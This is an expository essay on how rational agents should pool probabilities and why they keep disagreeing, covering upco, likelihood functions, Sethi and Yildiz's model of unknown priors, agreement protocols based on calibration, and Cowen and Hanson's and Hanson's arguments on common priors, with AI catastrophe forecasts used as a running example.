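"Updating on the Credences of Others" doesn't claim that upco is always best. The last condition, for instance, is appropriate only if the two people are equally competent and well informed.

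This argument is a good reason to prefer upco to averaging when the two probabilities are all anyone has to go on, but it doesn't make upco right for Jane and James. Dividing out their shared prior also makes the order irrelevant, because each report then multiplies a listener's odds by a fixed ratio. It does violate the condition that two people at 50% stay there. If Jane and James had each moved from 20% to 50%, each would have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and together they should reach 80%. Pettigrew and Weisberg justify the condition by saying that people at 50% have no opinion on the question, but that isn't true of someone whose evidence has brought them up from 20%.

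In effect, upco treats a speaker's posterior odds as a likelihood ratio. This is correct if the speaker's prior was 50%, because the likelihood ratio is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, which are then 1.

### When neither number is enough

Jane and James's coin can have only two biases. In Aumann's closing example, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the claim is that the next toss will land heads. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

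$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

a formula that goes back to Laplace. As Aumann noticed, a listener who hears Ann say "2/3" can't tell whether she saw one head in one toss or three heads in four. Her likelihood ratio wouldn't help, because the prior for heads is 1/2 and so both results have a ratio of 2.

The difference matters as soon as someone else has evidence too. Suppose Bob has tossed the coin four times and got one head and three tails. His posterior is 1/3 and his likelihood ratio is 1/2. If Ann saw one head, together they have two heads in five tosses, and their pooled posterior is 3/7, or about 43%. If she saw three heads and a tail, they have four heads in eight tosses, and their pooled posterior is 1/2. Multiplying Ann's ratio of 2 by Bob's 1/2 gives even odds, or a probability of 1/2, in both cases, which is correct only in the second.

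Multiplication fails because the tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but not given only the result of the next toss. Suppose you knew that the next toss would land heads. That would suggest that the coin favours heads, and you would give any one of Bob's tosses a 2/3 chance of landing heads. But you still wouldn't know the bias, so learning that Ann's toss had also landed heads would raise that chance to 3/4. Ann's evidence therefore helps to predict Bob's even when the claim is known to be true, which violates conditional independence.

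The size of the error depends on how much each person has seen. The table shows the case where Ann and Bob have identical results, each with a posterior of 2/3 and a likelihood ratio of 2.

| What each of them saw | Average of their posteriors | Multiplying their ratios | Pooled posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 toss | 67% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 heads in 4 tosses | 67% | 80% | 70% |
| 19 heads in 28 tosses | 67% | 80% | 67% |

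After 28 tosses, each of them already has a fairly good idea of the bias. The other's tosses mostly confirm it, and knowing the bias more precisely doesn't make the next toss much more predictable. Averaging, which did so badly for Jane and James, is nearly right here, and multiplying the ratios is far off. Pettigrew and Weisberg note in *Geometric Pooling* that averaging predictions about the next toss works well whenever two people have large, separate samples of the same size.

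If the listener knows that each person made $n$ tosses, the posteriors are enough. Pettigrew and Weisberg give a formula for this case, which corrects the average $m$ of the two posteriors:

$$\text{pooled posterior}=m\times\frac{n+2}{n+1}-\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

With $m=2/3$, this gives 75% for one toss each and 70% for four each. Someone who knows that Ann made four tosses and hears "2/3" can infer that she got three heads. The missing information is the number of tosses, which isn't part of her posterior or her likelihood ratio.

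### Reporting the whole likelihood function

Ann could instead report her *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of what she observed for every possible bias. If the bias towards heads is $\theta$, one head has probability $\theta$, while three heads and a tail, in a particular order, have probability $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. These are clearly different functions, though they imply the same ratio for the next toss. Since tosses are independent given the bias, a listener can multiply Ann's function by Bob's, which is $\theta(1-\theta)^3$:

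$$\theta\times\theta(1-\theta)^3=\theta^2(1-\theta)^3,\qquad \theta^3(1-\theta)\times\theta(1-\theta)^3=\theta^4(1-\theta)^4$$

The exponents are the total numbers of heads and tails. The first product corresponds to two heads and three tails, which gives a probability of 3/7 for heads on the next toss. The second corresponds to four of each, which gives 1/2.

Ann could also report her posterior for every possible bias. With a uniform prior, this posterior has the same shape as her likelihood function, so upco gives the exact answer when people apply it to each bias separately. Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate this with two people who each toss a coin 20 times, one getting 5 heads and the other 15. Multiplying their posteriors gives a curve with one peak at a bias of 1/2, just as 20 heads in 40 tosses would. Averaging them gives a curve with two humps, as if the coin were probably biased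 one way or the other. Both curves give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the chance of two heads in a row is 26% on the correct curve and 31% on the averaged one.

In this case, the numbers of heads and tails determine the whole curve, so the shortest way to report it completely is to describe the evidence.

Jane and James needed only a single ratio because their coin had two possible biases, so the likelihood function had only two values. With three possible biases, the ratio for a claim against its negation can depend on the priors. Suppose a coin lands heads 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the claim is that it is the 75% coin. One head is 1.5 times as probable with this coin as with the 50% coin, and 3 times as probable as with the 25% coin. If the two alternatives were equally likely before the toss, the ratio for the claim against its negation is 2. If the 50% coin was nine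 times as likely as the 25% coin, the ratio is about 1.6. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* concludes that, in general, there is no objective way to summarise an update about three outcomes as an update about two, because the summary depends on the prior odds between the outcomes it combines.

The speaker can avoid this problem by reporting how probable the evidence is under each possibility. For one head, these probabilities are in the proportions 3:2:1. If two people each report one head, a listener can multiply the proportions term by term to get 9:4:1. A listener who initially thinks the three coins are equally likely then gives the claim a probability of 9/14, or about 64%. Using a single likelihood ratio of 2 for each head would have given 67%.

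## What can be learned from a probability when priors are unknown?

Suppose Ann announces a 20% probability of an AI catastrophe. Bob has seen no evidence, so his probability of 1% is also his prior. He trusts Ann to have reasoned correctly from whatever evidence she has seen, but he doesn't know her prior.

If Ann also started at 1%, her odds have risen from 1:99 to 1:4, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 25, and Bob should move up to 20%. If she started at 50%, her odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and Bob should move down to about 0.25%. These two probabilities for Bob differ by a factor of 80.

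Bob could treat the announcement itself as evidence and ask how likely Ann was to make it. Suppose he thinks the two starting points are equally likely. If she started at 1%, he thinks the probability that her evidence would take her to 20% is 50% if the catastrophe is coming and 2% if it isn't. If she started at 50%, those probabilities are 20% and 80%. Averaging over the starting points, he expects to hear "20%" with a probability of 35% if the catastrophe is coming and 41% if it isn't. The announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.85, which moves Bob from 1% to about 0.85%. He learns almost nothing from it, even though Ann has fairly strong evidence whichever starting point she had.

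### A conversation in which nobody knows anyone's prior

The economists Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, study what happens when everyone in a conversation has Bob's problem. The people in their model estimate an unknown quantity $\theta$ rather than the probability of a claim. Ann's prior for $\theta$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. She then sees a private signal $x$, which is $\theta$ plus random noise with variance $\tau^2$. Everyone agrees about how noisy the signals are. Her first announcement $a$ is a weighted average of her prior mean and her signal:

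$$a=\frac{\tau^2\mu+x}{1+\tau^2}$$

If $\tau^2$ is 1, Ann's announcement is the midpoint between her prior mean and her signal. When she announces 1, she may have started with a prior mean of 0 and seen a signal of 2, or started with a prior mean of 2 and seen a signal of 0.

If Bob knows her prior mean, he can recover her signal as $x=2a-\mu$, much as he could recover a likelihood ratio by dividing her posterior odds by her prior odds. When everyone knows everyone's prior, one round of announcements reveals all the evidence. People with different priors will still disagree afterwards, but only because of those priors. With two people, a third of the gap between their prior means remains.

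Now suppose Bob knows only what people like Ann typically believe. Her prior mean comes from a bell curve with mean $m$ and, say, variance 1. Bob also thinks that her departure from $m$ has nothing to do with the truth. (If he thought it did, Sethi and Yildiz would count that part of her outlook as evidence.) The best he can do is to use $m$ in place of $\mu$. His reading of her signal is then twice as noisy as before, so he gives it less weight. If his own first announcement was $b$, his second is

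$$\frac{2b+2a-\mu}{3}\ \text{ if he knows her prior,}\qquad \frac{4b+2a-m}{5}\ \text{ if he doesn't.}$$

Ann and Bob learn nothing from each other's second announcements, whereas people with a common prior could keep learning from repeated announcements in the dialogues described earlier. Ann already has every number in the second formula, so she could have worked out Bob's second announcement herself, and Bob could have worked out hers. However long they talk, neither revises again, and part of each person's evidence stays hidden.

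Guessing a person's prior from their group can make people disagree who would otherwise have agreed. In Sethi and Yildiz's example, Ann and Bob both start at 1, both see a signal of 1, and both announce 1. But Ann comes from a group whose members typically start at 0, and Bob from one whose members typically start at 2. Ann assumes that Bob started at 2, so she takes his "1" to mean that he saw a low signal, and she lowers her estimate to 0.8. Bob assumes that Ann started at 0, so he infers that she saw a high signal and raises his estimate to 1.2. Something similar could happen when a safety researcher says "10%" to a listener who assumes that all safety researchers start near 50%. The listener would find the figure reassuring, even if the researcher had started at 1%.

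### Why correlated priors reveal more

The outcome changes if Ann can infer something about Bob's prior from her own. Sethi and Yildiz suggest that priors might be correlated because people form them from overlapping sets of historical facts. Ann's reaction to Bob's announcement then depends on what she thinks his prior is, which depends on her own prior.

Suppose Ann started at 0 and saw a signal of 2, while Bob started at 2 and saw a signal of 0. Both announce 1. The typical prior for each of them is 1, and the noise and spread are as before. The table shows their later estimates under three assumptions.

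| What they know about each other's priors | Second estimates (Ann, Bob) | Final estimates (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact priors | 0.67, 1.33 | 0.67, 1.33 |
| Only what is typical, with independent priors | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only what is typical, with a correlation of 1/2 | 1.11, 0.89 | 0.67, 1.33 |

In the last row, Ann's prior is low, so she supposes that Bob's is fairly low too, at 0.5. She takes his announcement of 1 to mean that his signal was 1.5, and raises her estimate to 1.11. Bob can calculate that she would have stayed at 1 if her prior had been typical. He can infer from the increase that her prior was low, and from its size that it was exactly 0. He can then recover her signal, and she can recover his in the same way. By the third announcement, they have the estimates they would have reached if they had known each other's priors from the beginning.

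In the middle row, they agree on 1 only because neither knows that the other's evidence points the opposite way from their own. If they had known, they would have disagreed. On average, though, not knowing each other's priors increases disagreement. With the same noise and spread, two people from groups with different typical priors can expect to keep 40% of the gap between those typical priors if they don't know each other's priors, and 33% if they do.

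Sethi and Yildiz prove that, apart from rare exceptions, exchanging probabilities reveals all the evidence whenever each person's prior is correlated, however weakly, with at least one other person's. Relying on this result in practice would be a mistake.

 

With a correlation of 0.01, moving Ann's prior by one unit would change her second announcement by only 0.002, so any rounding would hide it. Sethi and Yildiz call full disclosure after two rounds an artefact of their simplifying assumptions. They expect people who can't draw such fine inferences from each other's reactions to behave much as if their priors were independent.

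### Large groups

The problem gets worse as the same amount of evidence is spread over more people. Suppose priors are independent and the signals of everyone in a conversation are together as informative as one signal with a noise variance of 1, however many people take part. If everyone knew everyone's prior, two people from groups with different typical priors would expect to keep half of the gap between them in a conversation of any size. If they don't know each other's priors, they expect to keep 60% of it when only they are talking, 85% in a conversation of 10 people and 98% in one of 100. As the number of people grows, the expected gap approaches what it would be if they had received no evidence and never spoken.

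In the group of 100, each person's signal is so weak that their first announcement is an average with 100 times as much weight on their prior as on the signal. To recover the signal, a listener has to multiply the announcement by 101 and subtract 100 times the speaker's prior. Any error in the listener's estimate of the prior is therefore multiplied by 100, and averaging over 100 speakers isn't enough to cancel errors that large.

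A survey of P(doom) may be close to this case. If most respondents have little evidence that others lack, the spread in their answers mainly reflects their priors, and publishing the answers shouldn't bring people much closer to agreement. This assumes that other people's priors contain no information about the truth. A reader who thinks experts' priors are better than their own has a reason to move towards them anyway.

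Sethi and Yildiz also consider a society with two groups, in which people know the priors of their own group's members but not those of the other group. Outsiders can eventually work out a group's evidence by watching how its members react to each other. Until then, the opinions of people who started out alike can diverge. Suppose everyone typically starts at 0, the truth is 9, and a fifth of a very large population belongs to the smaller group. With the same amount of total evidence as above, the second announcements average 1.5 in the smaller group and 4 in the larger one, because members of the smaller group can interpret fewer people's announcements. Both averages reach 4.5 in the next round. Sethi and Yildiz warn that the majority may meanwhile dismiss the minority's views as "bizarre" and blame bad reasoning, when the cause is that the minority had less usable information.

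### Learning a person's prior from experience

People who talk often can learn each other's tendencies. In the two-person model, suppose Ann's prior is the same distance above or below the typical prior on every question. Once the answer to a question is known, Bob can double her announcement and subtract the true value, which leaves her prior plus the noise in her signal. After nine such questions, his uncertainty about her prior, measured as a variance, has fallen from 1 to 0.1. He can then infer her next signal from her announcement nearly as well as if he knew her prior exactly.

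Even if the answers are never revealed, Bob can make progress by comparing Ann's announcements with his own estimates, though this takes 50% more questions. But he is measuring her leaning against his own prior, so if his prior is wrong, he will attribute his own error to her. Ann may do the same to him. Without answers, neither can tell from the comparison whose prior is better, though both can still learn what the other's evidence is.

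For AI risk, this requires Ann's leaning to carry over from one question to another. A listener who has heard her views on many new technologies may know that she tends to expect the worst, but not whether she started out more worried about AI than about the others.

### Sharing a prior without knowing it

In the example where Ann and Bob both started at 1, they had a common prior but still ended up disagreeing, because neither knew that they had it. The philosopher Lederman shows in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's theorem also depends on such knowledge. Its proof requires that the two people share a prior and that it be common knowledge which prior they share.

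Lederman's first example has six states and a claim that is true in the even-numbered ones. The two people are called Evens and Odds. Evens has a uniform prior of 1/6 on each state, whichever state is actual. Odds has the same prior in states 1, 2 and 3, but in states 4, 5 and 6 he has a skewed prior that gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the other five states.

| True state | Is the claim true? | Evens's cell | Evens's posterior | Odds's cell | Odds's prior | Odds's posterior |
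|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | {1,2} | 1/2 | {1,2,3} | uniform | 1/3 |
| 2 | yes | {1,2} | 1/2 | {1,2,3} | uniform | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | {3,4} | 1/2 | {1,2,3} | uniform | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | {3,4} | 1/2 | {4,5,6} | skewed | 1/3 |
| 5 | no | {5,6} | 1/2 | {4,5,6} | skewed | 1/3 |
| 6 | yes | {5,6} | 1/2 | {4,5,6} | skewed | 1/3 |

If the true state is 1, both people have the uniform prior and both have updated correctly. Evens's posterior is 1/2 in every state and Odds's is 1/3 in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge even though they differ. But it isn't common knowledge that they share a prior. Odds can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens couldn't rule out state 4, where Odds would have the skewed prior. If Odds had the uniform prior in every state, his posterior in the last three states would be 2/3. His average would then be 1/2, the same as Evens's, as Aumann's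 proof requires.

Exchanging posteriors can't help them, because they would announce the same two numbers in every state and so rule nothing out. But if they described their evidence, both would know that the state was 1 or 2. Since they in fact share the uniform prior, both would then say 1/2.

It isn't enough for people to have common knowledge that they share some prior, either. In another of Lederman's examples, it is common knowledge that Leo and Ulrich always have the same prior, but there are two priors it could be. Their posteriors of 2/3 and 1/2 are common knowledge too. Two scientists with the same training might be in this position. They could be sure that they learned to weigh evidence in the same way but unable to say exactly what prior they learned.

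Doubts about someone's reasoning can have the same effect. In Lederman's example, Arnheim and Diotima have common knowledge of a uniform prior over six states. Diotima updates correctly in the actual state but would have made a mistake in some of the others. Arnheim can't tell which kind of state they are in, and their posteriors of 1/3 and 1/2 are common knowledge. So people can disagree because one of them might have reasoned badly, even though neither did.

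Aaronson concluded that lasting disagreement must come above all from different priors. Lederman's cases show that this doesn't follow, because people with the same prior may also keep disagreeing if they don't know enough about each other. Lederman admits that the finite examples feel artificial, and they depend on exact probabilities. If the skewed prior gave state 5 slightly more weight, Odds's announcement would reveal which cell he was in. But Sethi and Yildiz's example supports the same conclusion without depending on any such coincidence.

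### Replacing the prior with a track record

Recent work in computer science suggests that people may not need a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a requirement that predictions match outcomes over a long run of cases. In one example, a doctor and a machine learning model predict outcomes for one patient a day. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns announcing predictions until their predictions are close enough, and then both receive the patient's actual outcome.

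The requirement is called *conversation calibration*. On the days when the doctor said 40% and the model then predicted 30%, the outcome must have occurred 30% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the doctor's predictions as well as the model's. Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior would meet this condition on average, but so can an algorithm that has no prior and adjusts its predictions according to its past errors.

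If both sides are calibrated in this way, then over a long enough run they come within $\varepsilon$ of each other on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days, after at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ announcements. This is the limit that Aaronson proved for Bayesians with a common prior, and the reason is similar. Suppose one side says $v'$ and the other replies $v$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over all such days, $y$ averages $v$, so

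$$\text{average of }(v'-y)^2=\text{average of }(v-y)^2+(v-v')^2$$

In the example, the doctor's average squared error is 0.22 and the model's is 0.21. The difference, 0.01, is the square of the 10-point gap between their predictions. Every large disagreement therefore makes the next prediction noticeably more accurate, and since the error can't fall below zero, large disagreements can't continue for long.

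A record of this kind would solve Bob's problem at the start of this section without his needing to know Ann's prior. He could look up every past question on which he said 1% and Ann said 20%. If the event happened in 20% of those cases, he should move to 20%, and if it almost never happened, he should lower his estimate.

Agreement still wouldn't guarantee that the two sides had pooled their evidence, so *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a stronger condition. Each side's predictions must be at least as accurate as those of any rule in a chosen class that uses only that side's information, and this must again hold for each pair of announced numbers. If the rules are weighted sums of what each side observes, the final predictions are about as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything both sides observe. That can be better than either side could do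 alone, but it doesn't help with the two dice, where no weighted sum of the rolls predicts a match better than a constant guess of 1/6.

These results remove the need for a prior only where there are outcomes to learn from. In the main versions of both protocols, the two sides see the true answer every day. The 2025 paper also has a version that learns from a fixed sample of past cases, but it needs the answers to those cases. Later work also relies on such data. In *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, by Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), agents pass on only their predictions, but each fits its predictions to a fixed distribution of observations and outcomes. For a single conversation about a single case, Collina and her co-authors go back to assuming two Bayesians who share the correct prior.

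An AI catastrophe is a single case, so there is no record of how often catastrophes happened when Ann said 20% and Bob said 1%. Years without a catastrophe provide some evidence, but they do little to distinguish between small probabilities. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of getting through ten years safely, so ten safe years would only slightly favor a forecaster who said 0.01% a year over one who said 1%.

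Ann and Bob could build up a record of predictions on other questions, such as elections or next year's AI benchmarks. If about 20% of Ann's 20% predictions came true, that would be some reason to take her seriously. But she could be well calibrated over the whole record and still make large errors on a few unusual questions. The guarantee of agreement has the same limitation. If it allows exceptions on 5% of 1,000 questions, two people could agree on 950 and remain far apart on the other 50, which might include every question about AI catastrophe.

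## Does persistent disagreement show irrationality or dishonesty?

People who respect each other often go on disagreeing after each has heard the other's opinion, and this rarely embarrasses them. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue from Aumann's theorem that most of this disagreement is dishonest. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson are economists, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

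1. Honest people who seek the truth and share a prior do not knowingly disagree.
2. People knowingly disagree all the time, so they must have different priors or care about something besides the truth.
3. The best explanation is that people favour themselves. Each assumes, without much evidence, that they reason better than others.
4. People condemn this habit when they see it in others.
5. So people who disagree are typically violating standards that they hold others to.

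Cowen and Hanson use "dishonest" only to mean violating a standard that you apply to others. This is closer to hypocrisy than to lying, and they think it is usually unconscious. They reject the explanation that people simply lie about their opinions, because most people have a strong impression that they believe what they say. To show that a disagreement is dishonest in this sense, they only need to know which differences in priors people think are rational, whereas showing that it is irrational would require settling the harder question of which differences are rational.

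They argue that the first step doesn't depend on perfect reasoners. A company full of irrational employees can still make rational public statements if its chief executive treats their reports as data and corrects for their biases. Similarly, people with many biases would agree if each had a "rational core" that made the final judgment. Hanson also studied people who can't do all the calculations of a perfect Bayesian but try to come as close as they can. He found that if they make a few simple calculations, they can agree to disagree about facts only if they would also agree to disagree about questions where private information is irrelevant, such as the value of a distant digit of π.

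Cowen and Hanson cite two surveys as evidence that people favour themselves. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In the other, almost half the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. This confidence can produce disagreement on any subject. Suppose Ann and Bob form first impressions of a question that depend partly on their moods and on how they happened to hear about it. If each thinks the other is more easily swayed by such influences, each will stick to their own impression.

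Cowen and Hanson doubt that people are born with different priors on every topic, because people can have independent opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA. But one inherited belief, that you reason better than others, would be enough to produce such differences. Cowen and Hanson find this belief hard to defend, because Ann must admit that if she had been Bob, she would have thought that Bob reasoned better. Which of them is more likely to be right should depend on facts such as their experience and education, not on which of them she happens to be.

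The inference from self-favouring beliefs to dishonesty is weaker. People mostly criticise others for self-favouring beliefs held without sufficient reason, as when a school administrator picks his own son for an award. Someone in a dispute usually thinks they have reasons, such as a project that went well. If they overrate this evidence, they are mistaken but haven't knowingly broken their own rule. Cowen and Hanson reply that such people are deceiving themselves, and point out that academics who accept the theory still disagree, even with each other.

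That suggests learning the theory isn't enough to end disagreement, but it doesn't establish that self-deception is the cause. Sethi and Yildiz showed that honest people can also keep disagreeing because they don't know each other's priors. Cowen and Hanson leave this possibility out, because in the standard model everyone's prior is common knowledge by definition.

They also try to estimate how rare honest disputants are. They call someone *meta-rational* if that person seeks only the truth, acts as if they understand the theory of disagreement, and keeps to the standards most people uphold. Suppose a fraction $f$ of $N$ people are meta-rational, and everyone has $C$ conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other. Then about

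$$\frac{f^2\,C\,N}{2}$$

pairs of people should have no dishonest disagreements left. If one in ten thousand of two million academics were meta-rational and each had a thousand long conversations, there would be ten such pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, except perhaps in relationships like those between a cult leader and a follower. But ten pairs among two million people would be easy to overlook. If one academic in a hundred were meta-rational, there would be 100,000 pairs, which would be much harder to miss. So the estimate is decent evidence that such people aren't common, but poor evidence that there are almost none.

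### Why nobody can publicly foresee a disagreement

Aumann's theorem applies to the end of a conversation, when announcing an estimate no longer changes anyone's mind. Real conversations usually stop before that. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a related result that applies at any point in a conversation. If Ann and Bob share a prior, she can't tell him whether his future estimate will be higher or lower than her present one.

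Ann can privately foresee whether Bob's estimate will be higher or lower than hers. In Aumann's four-state example, the claim is true in $a$ and $d$, Ann knows that the state is $a$ or $b$, and Bob knows only that it isn't $d$. Ann's estimate is 1/2, and she knows that Bob's is 1/3. Suppose she tells him, "You will be lower than me." If she had known only that the state was $c$ or $d$, she would have expected his estimate to average 2/3, above her own 1/2. Bob can therefore infer that the state is $a$ or $b$, so he moves to 1/2 and their estimates no longer differ.

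The general proof uses the same averaging step as Aumann's. Let $X$ be Ann's estimate, $Y$ Bob's later estimate, and $Z$ the value she now expects $Y$ to have. Let $M$ be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between Ann now and Bob later. Averaged over $M$, all three numbers equal the probability of the claim given $M$, so

$$\text{average of }(Z-X)\text{ over }M=0$$

If it is common knowledge that $Z$ is at least as high as $X$, the difference is never negative in $M$. Nonnegative numbers can average zero only if they are all zero, so $Z=X$. The result holds even if Bob receives new private evidence in the meantime.

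Aaronson shows how much this differs from ordinary conversation. Bob says there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Ann replies that the chance is 90%. Most people in her place would expect Bob to move a little, perhaps to 10% or 15%. But if they share a prior, she must expect his next estimate to average 90%, because her figure already takes into account what his 5% told her about his evidence. He might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

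Bob's next estimate can't be higher than 100%, so Ann can expect it to average 90% only if she thinks low estimates are unlikely. She can give at most a 20% chance that he will say 50% or less, and at most about a 10.5% chance that he will stay at 5%.

### One conversation and many

Hanson's result is compatible with Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's theorem that perfect Bayesians could have produced any finite dialogue that stops short of certainty. In one of their dialogues, Ann keeps saying 75% while Bob twice answers 25%. Such a dialogue can happen even though Hanson's result limits what Ann can expect.

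When Ann says 75%, she must expect Bob's reply to average 75%, so she can give at most a 1/3 chance that he will say 25% or less. If he does and she repeats 75%, the same limit applies to his next reply. At the start, she could therefore give at most a 1/9 chance to hearing two such replies in a row while she stayed at 75%, and less than a 1 in 59,000 chance to hearing ten. A conversation this unlikely can still happen once, but not regularly.

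A better test would therefore be to collect many exchanges on unrelated subjects in which one person says 5% and the other replies 90%. If the first person's next estimates averaged 15%, bad luck would not be a plausible explanation. The two people also could not have misjudged the averages for long, because they would have noticed the pattern and corrected for it.

The test is harder to apply to improbable claims. Suppose Bob gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1% and Ann then says 10%. She must expect his next estimate to average 10%, but she could still think it about 91% likely that he will stay at 1%, if she expects him to jump to 100% otherwise. So a sceptic who hears a higher number and doesn't move may be rational. It would be more suspicious if a large group of sceptics all stayed at 1%, because some of them should have become very worried.

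Even a clear pattern wouldn't show which assumption had failed. The people might be irrational or dishonest, have different priors, or not know each other's priors. Hanson thinks his result should be easier to test than earlier ones, "although far from easy".

Asking people in detail about a single dispute wouldn't settle whether they share a prior, either. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved this for people whose priors differ but who agree about which states are possible. For any finite depth, some model with a common prior gives the same beliefs about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on up to that depth. An interviewer could ask Ann what she thinks Bob thinks she thinks, and continue for a hundred levels, without being able to rule out a common prior.

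Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable changes of opinion can be rational. He agrees that people's opinions often diverge in predictable ways, and that standard Bayesian assumptions make this irrational whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust. He therefore rejects those assumptions.

### Must rational people share a prior?

The economist John Harsanyi argued that differences between people's probabilities are rational only if they come from differences in their information, a view usually called the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann noted in 1976 that his theorem might count as evidence against the doctrine, since some people respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily". He didn't think this was conclusive, because people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic biases. He also thought that reconciling people's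 probabilities makes sense if they are indirectly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul questions whether the idea of a shared prior makes sense. He distinguishes two ways to read models like Aumann's. In the first, the prior is only part of a mathematical description of what people now believe about the world and each other. In that case no one ever held the prior, and Gul argues that assuming it to be common has no clear meaning. In the second, the prior describes beliefs that people really had at an earlier stage, a reading Gul calls "distinctively non-Bayesian".

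Aumann replied in the same year. In Hanson's summary, Aumann holds that common priors follow from common knowledge of rationality, because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This restates Harsanyi's doctrine more than it defends it, since Gul could accept that people are rational and still deny that rationality determines a prior.

Other replies deal better with the complaint that nobody ever held the prior. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, restate the assumption so that it doesn't require an earlier stage. Cowen and Hanson add that a prior can describe what someone would believe if they knew almost nothing, and that this is no less real than other things theorists use to explain opinions. These replies show that the assumption is meaningful, but not that it is true. Nobody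 had a probability for an AI catastrophe before knowing anything, so two people who disagree about it can't look up their original priors and compare them.

In the standard theory of choice, a person's preferences and probabilities are both derived from that person's own decisions. The economist Stephen Morris (1995) asks why his profession nevertheless treats priors differently from preferences: "Why were the utilities accepted as personal, and the probabilities not?"

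One practical argument for assuming common priors is that if economists let priors differ, their models could produce virtually any outcome. Hellman, a mathematician, reports that this argument is common. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* denies the claim and credits Morris with having tried to show that it is false. Even if the argument were right, it would show only that common priors are convenient for people who build models.

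A better answer is that preferences needn't be about anything outside the person, whereas probabilities are estimates of something that is the same for everyone. Cowen and Hanson say it would be disturbing if two jurors who had heard the same evidence reached different conclusions because of personal traits unrelated to the crime. That is a good reason for each juror to doubt their first reaction, but it doesn't identify the prior both should have.

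One argument from betting does require people to offer identical odds. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 5% likely. An outsider can buy a ticket from Bob for $5 that pays $100 if the claim is true, and sell Ann the same kind of ticket for $90. Whether or not the claim is true, the outsider gains $85 and Ann and Bob lose $85 between them. Cowen and Hanson observe that a group can rule out such guaranteed losses only if all its members offer the same odds. But neither Ann nor Bob is individually certain to lose, and each considers their own bet fair. The argument therefore gives them a reason to agree on odds only if they pool their money.

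Cowen and Hanson also argue that people expect a person to keep the same prior over time, because if someone could rationally change priors from one moment to the next, almost any sequence of statements would count as rational. If this requirement holds because each earlier self causes the next, it might extend from parents to children, and through common ancestors to all humans. Most people would stop well before that, since a person's earlier and later selves are supposed to be one mind and a parent and child are not.

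### Where priors come from

Aaronson asks what could have caused two people's priors to differ. If the answer is their friends or their kindergarten teachers, he suggests going back to a time before those influences, when the two people had the same prior. What look like different priors are then posteriors after different experiences. Going back far enough leaves only genes to explain the difference, and Aaronson asks how confident anyone should be in an opinion if different genes would have given them the opposite one.

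But not every influence is evidence. A teacher's cheerful manner can make a pupil more optimistic without giving the pupil any information about whether optimism is justified. The pupil didn't reach the new outlook by Bayes' rule, so looking back at the pupil's earlier beliefs won't recover a prior that explains it. The way the outlook arose does give the pupil a reason to distrust it.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, makes a more precise argument. He imagines each person at a stage before they have received a prior. At this stage, Ann has a *pre-prior*, which gives probabilities both to facts about the world and to the priors that she and Bob might receive. Hanson's *pre-rationality* condition says that once she learns who received which prior, her pre-prior should agree with the prior she received:

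$$q_A(E\mid p_A,p_B)=p_A(E)$$

Here $q_A$ is Ann's pre-prior, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the priors that she and Bob receive, and $E$ is any event.

His example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose Ann's prior that it is infinite is 80% and Bob's is 30%, and she thinks it was equally likely that they would receive each other's priors instead. The condition requires her pre-prior to give an infinite universe a probability of 80% if she receives the higher prior and 30% if she receives the lower one. By Bayes' rule, she must think she had about a 73% chance of receiving the higher prior if the universe is infinite, but only about a 22% chance if it is finite.

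So Ann has to believe that the process that gave her a prior somehow depended on the size of the universe. She must also believe that Bob's prior carries no information about that size beyond what hers carries. This is hard to reconcile with genetics, because siblings inherit any genes for optimism or pessimism by chance, whatever the size of the universe. If Ann accepts that the universe is equally likely to be infinite whichever of them received the higher prior, the condition forces the two priors to be equal.

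In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson sums up what someone with an uncommon prior must believe as "my prior had special origins". He imagines somebody using a brain probe to alter your prior at random. You would probably want to reverse that change, and he thinks you should be equally unwilling to rely on the accidents that produced your original prior.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, another blog post, calls the argument interesting but "not clearly right". The argument's conclusion follows from the condition, but the condition doesn't determine which prior Ann and Bob should share. Hanson doesn't assume their pre-priors are the same. Ann might decide that without the accidents of her birth and upbringing she would have said 60%, while Bob decides that without his he would have said 40%. Neither would then be relying on an accident they had identified,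 but they would still disagree.

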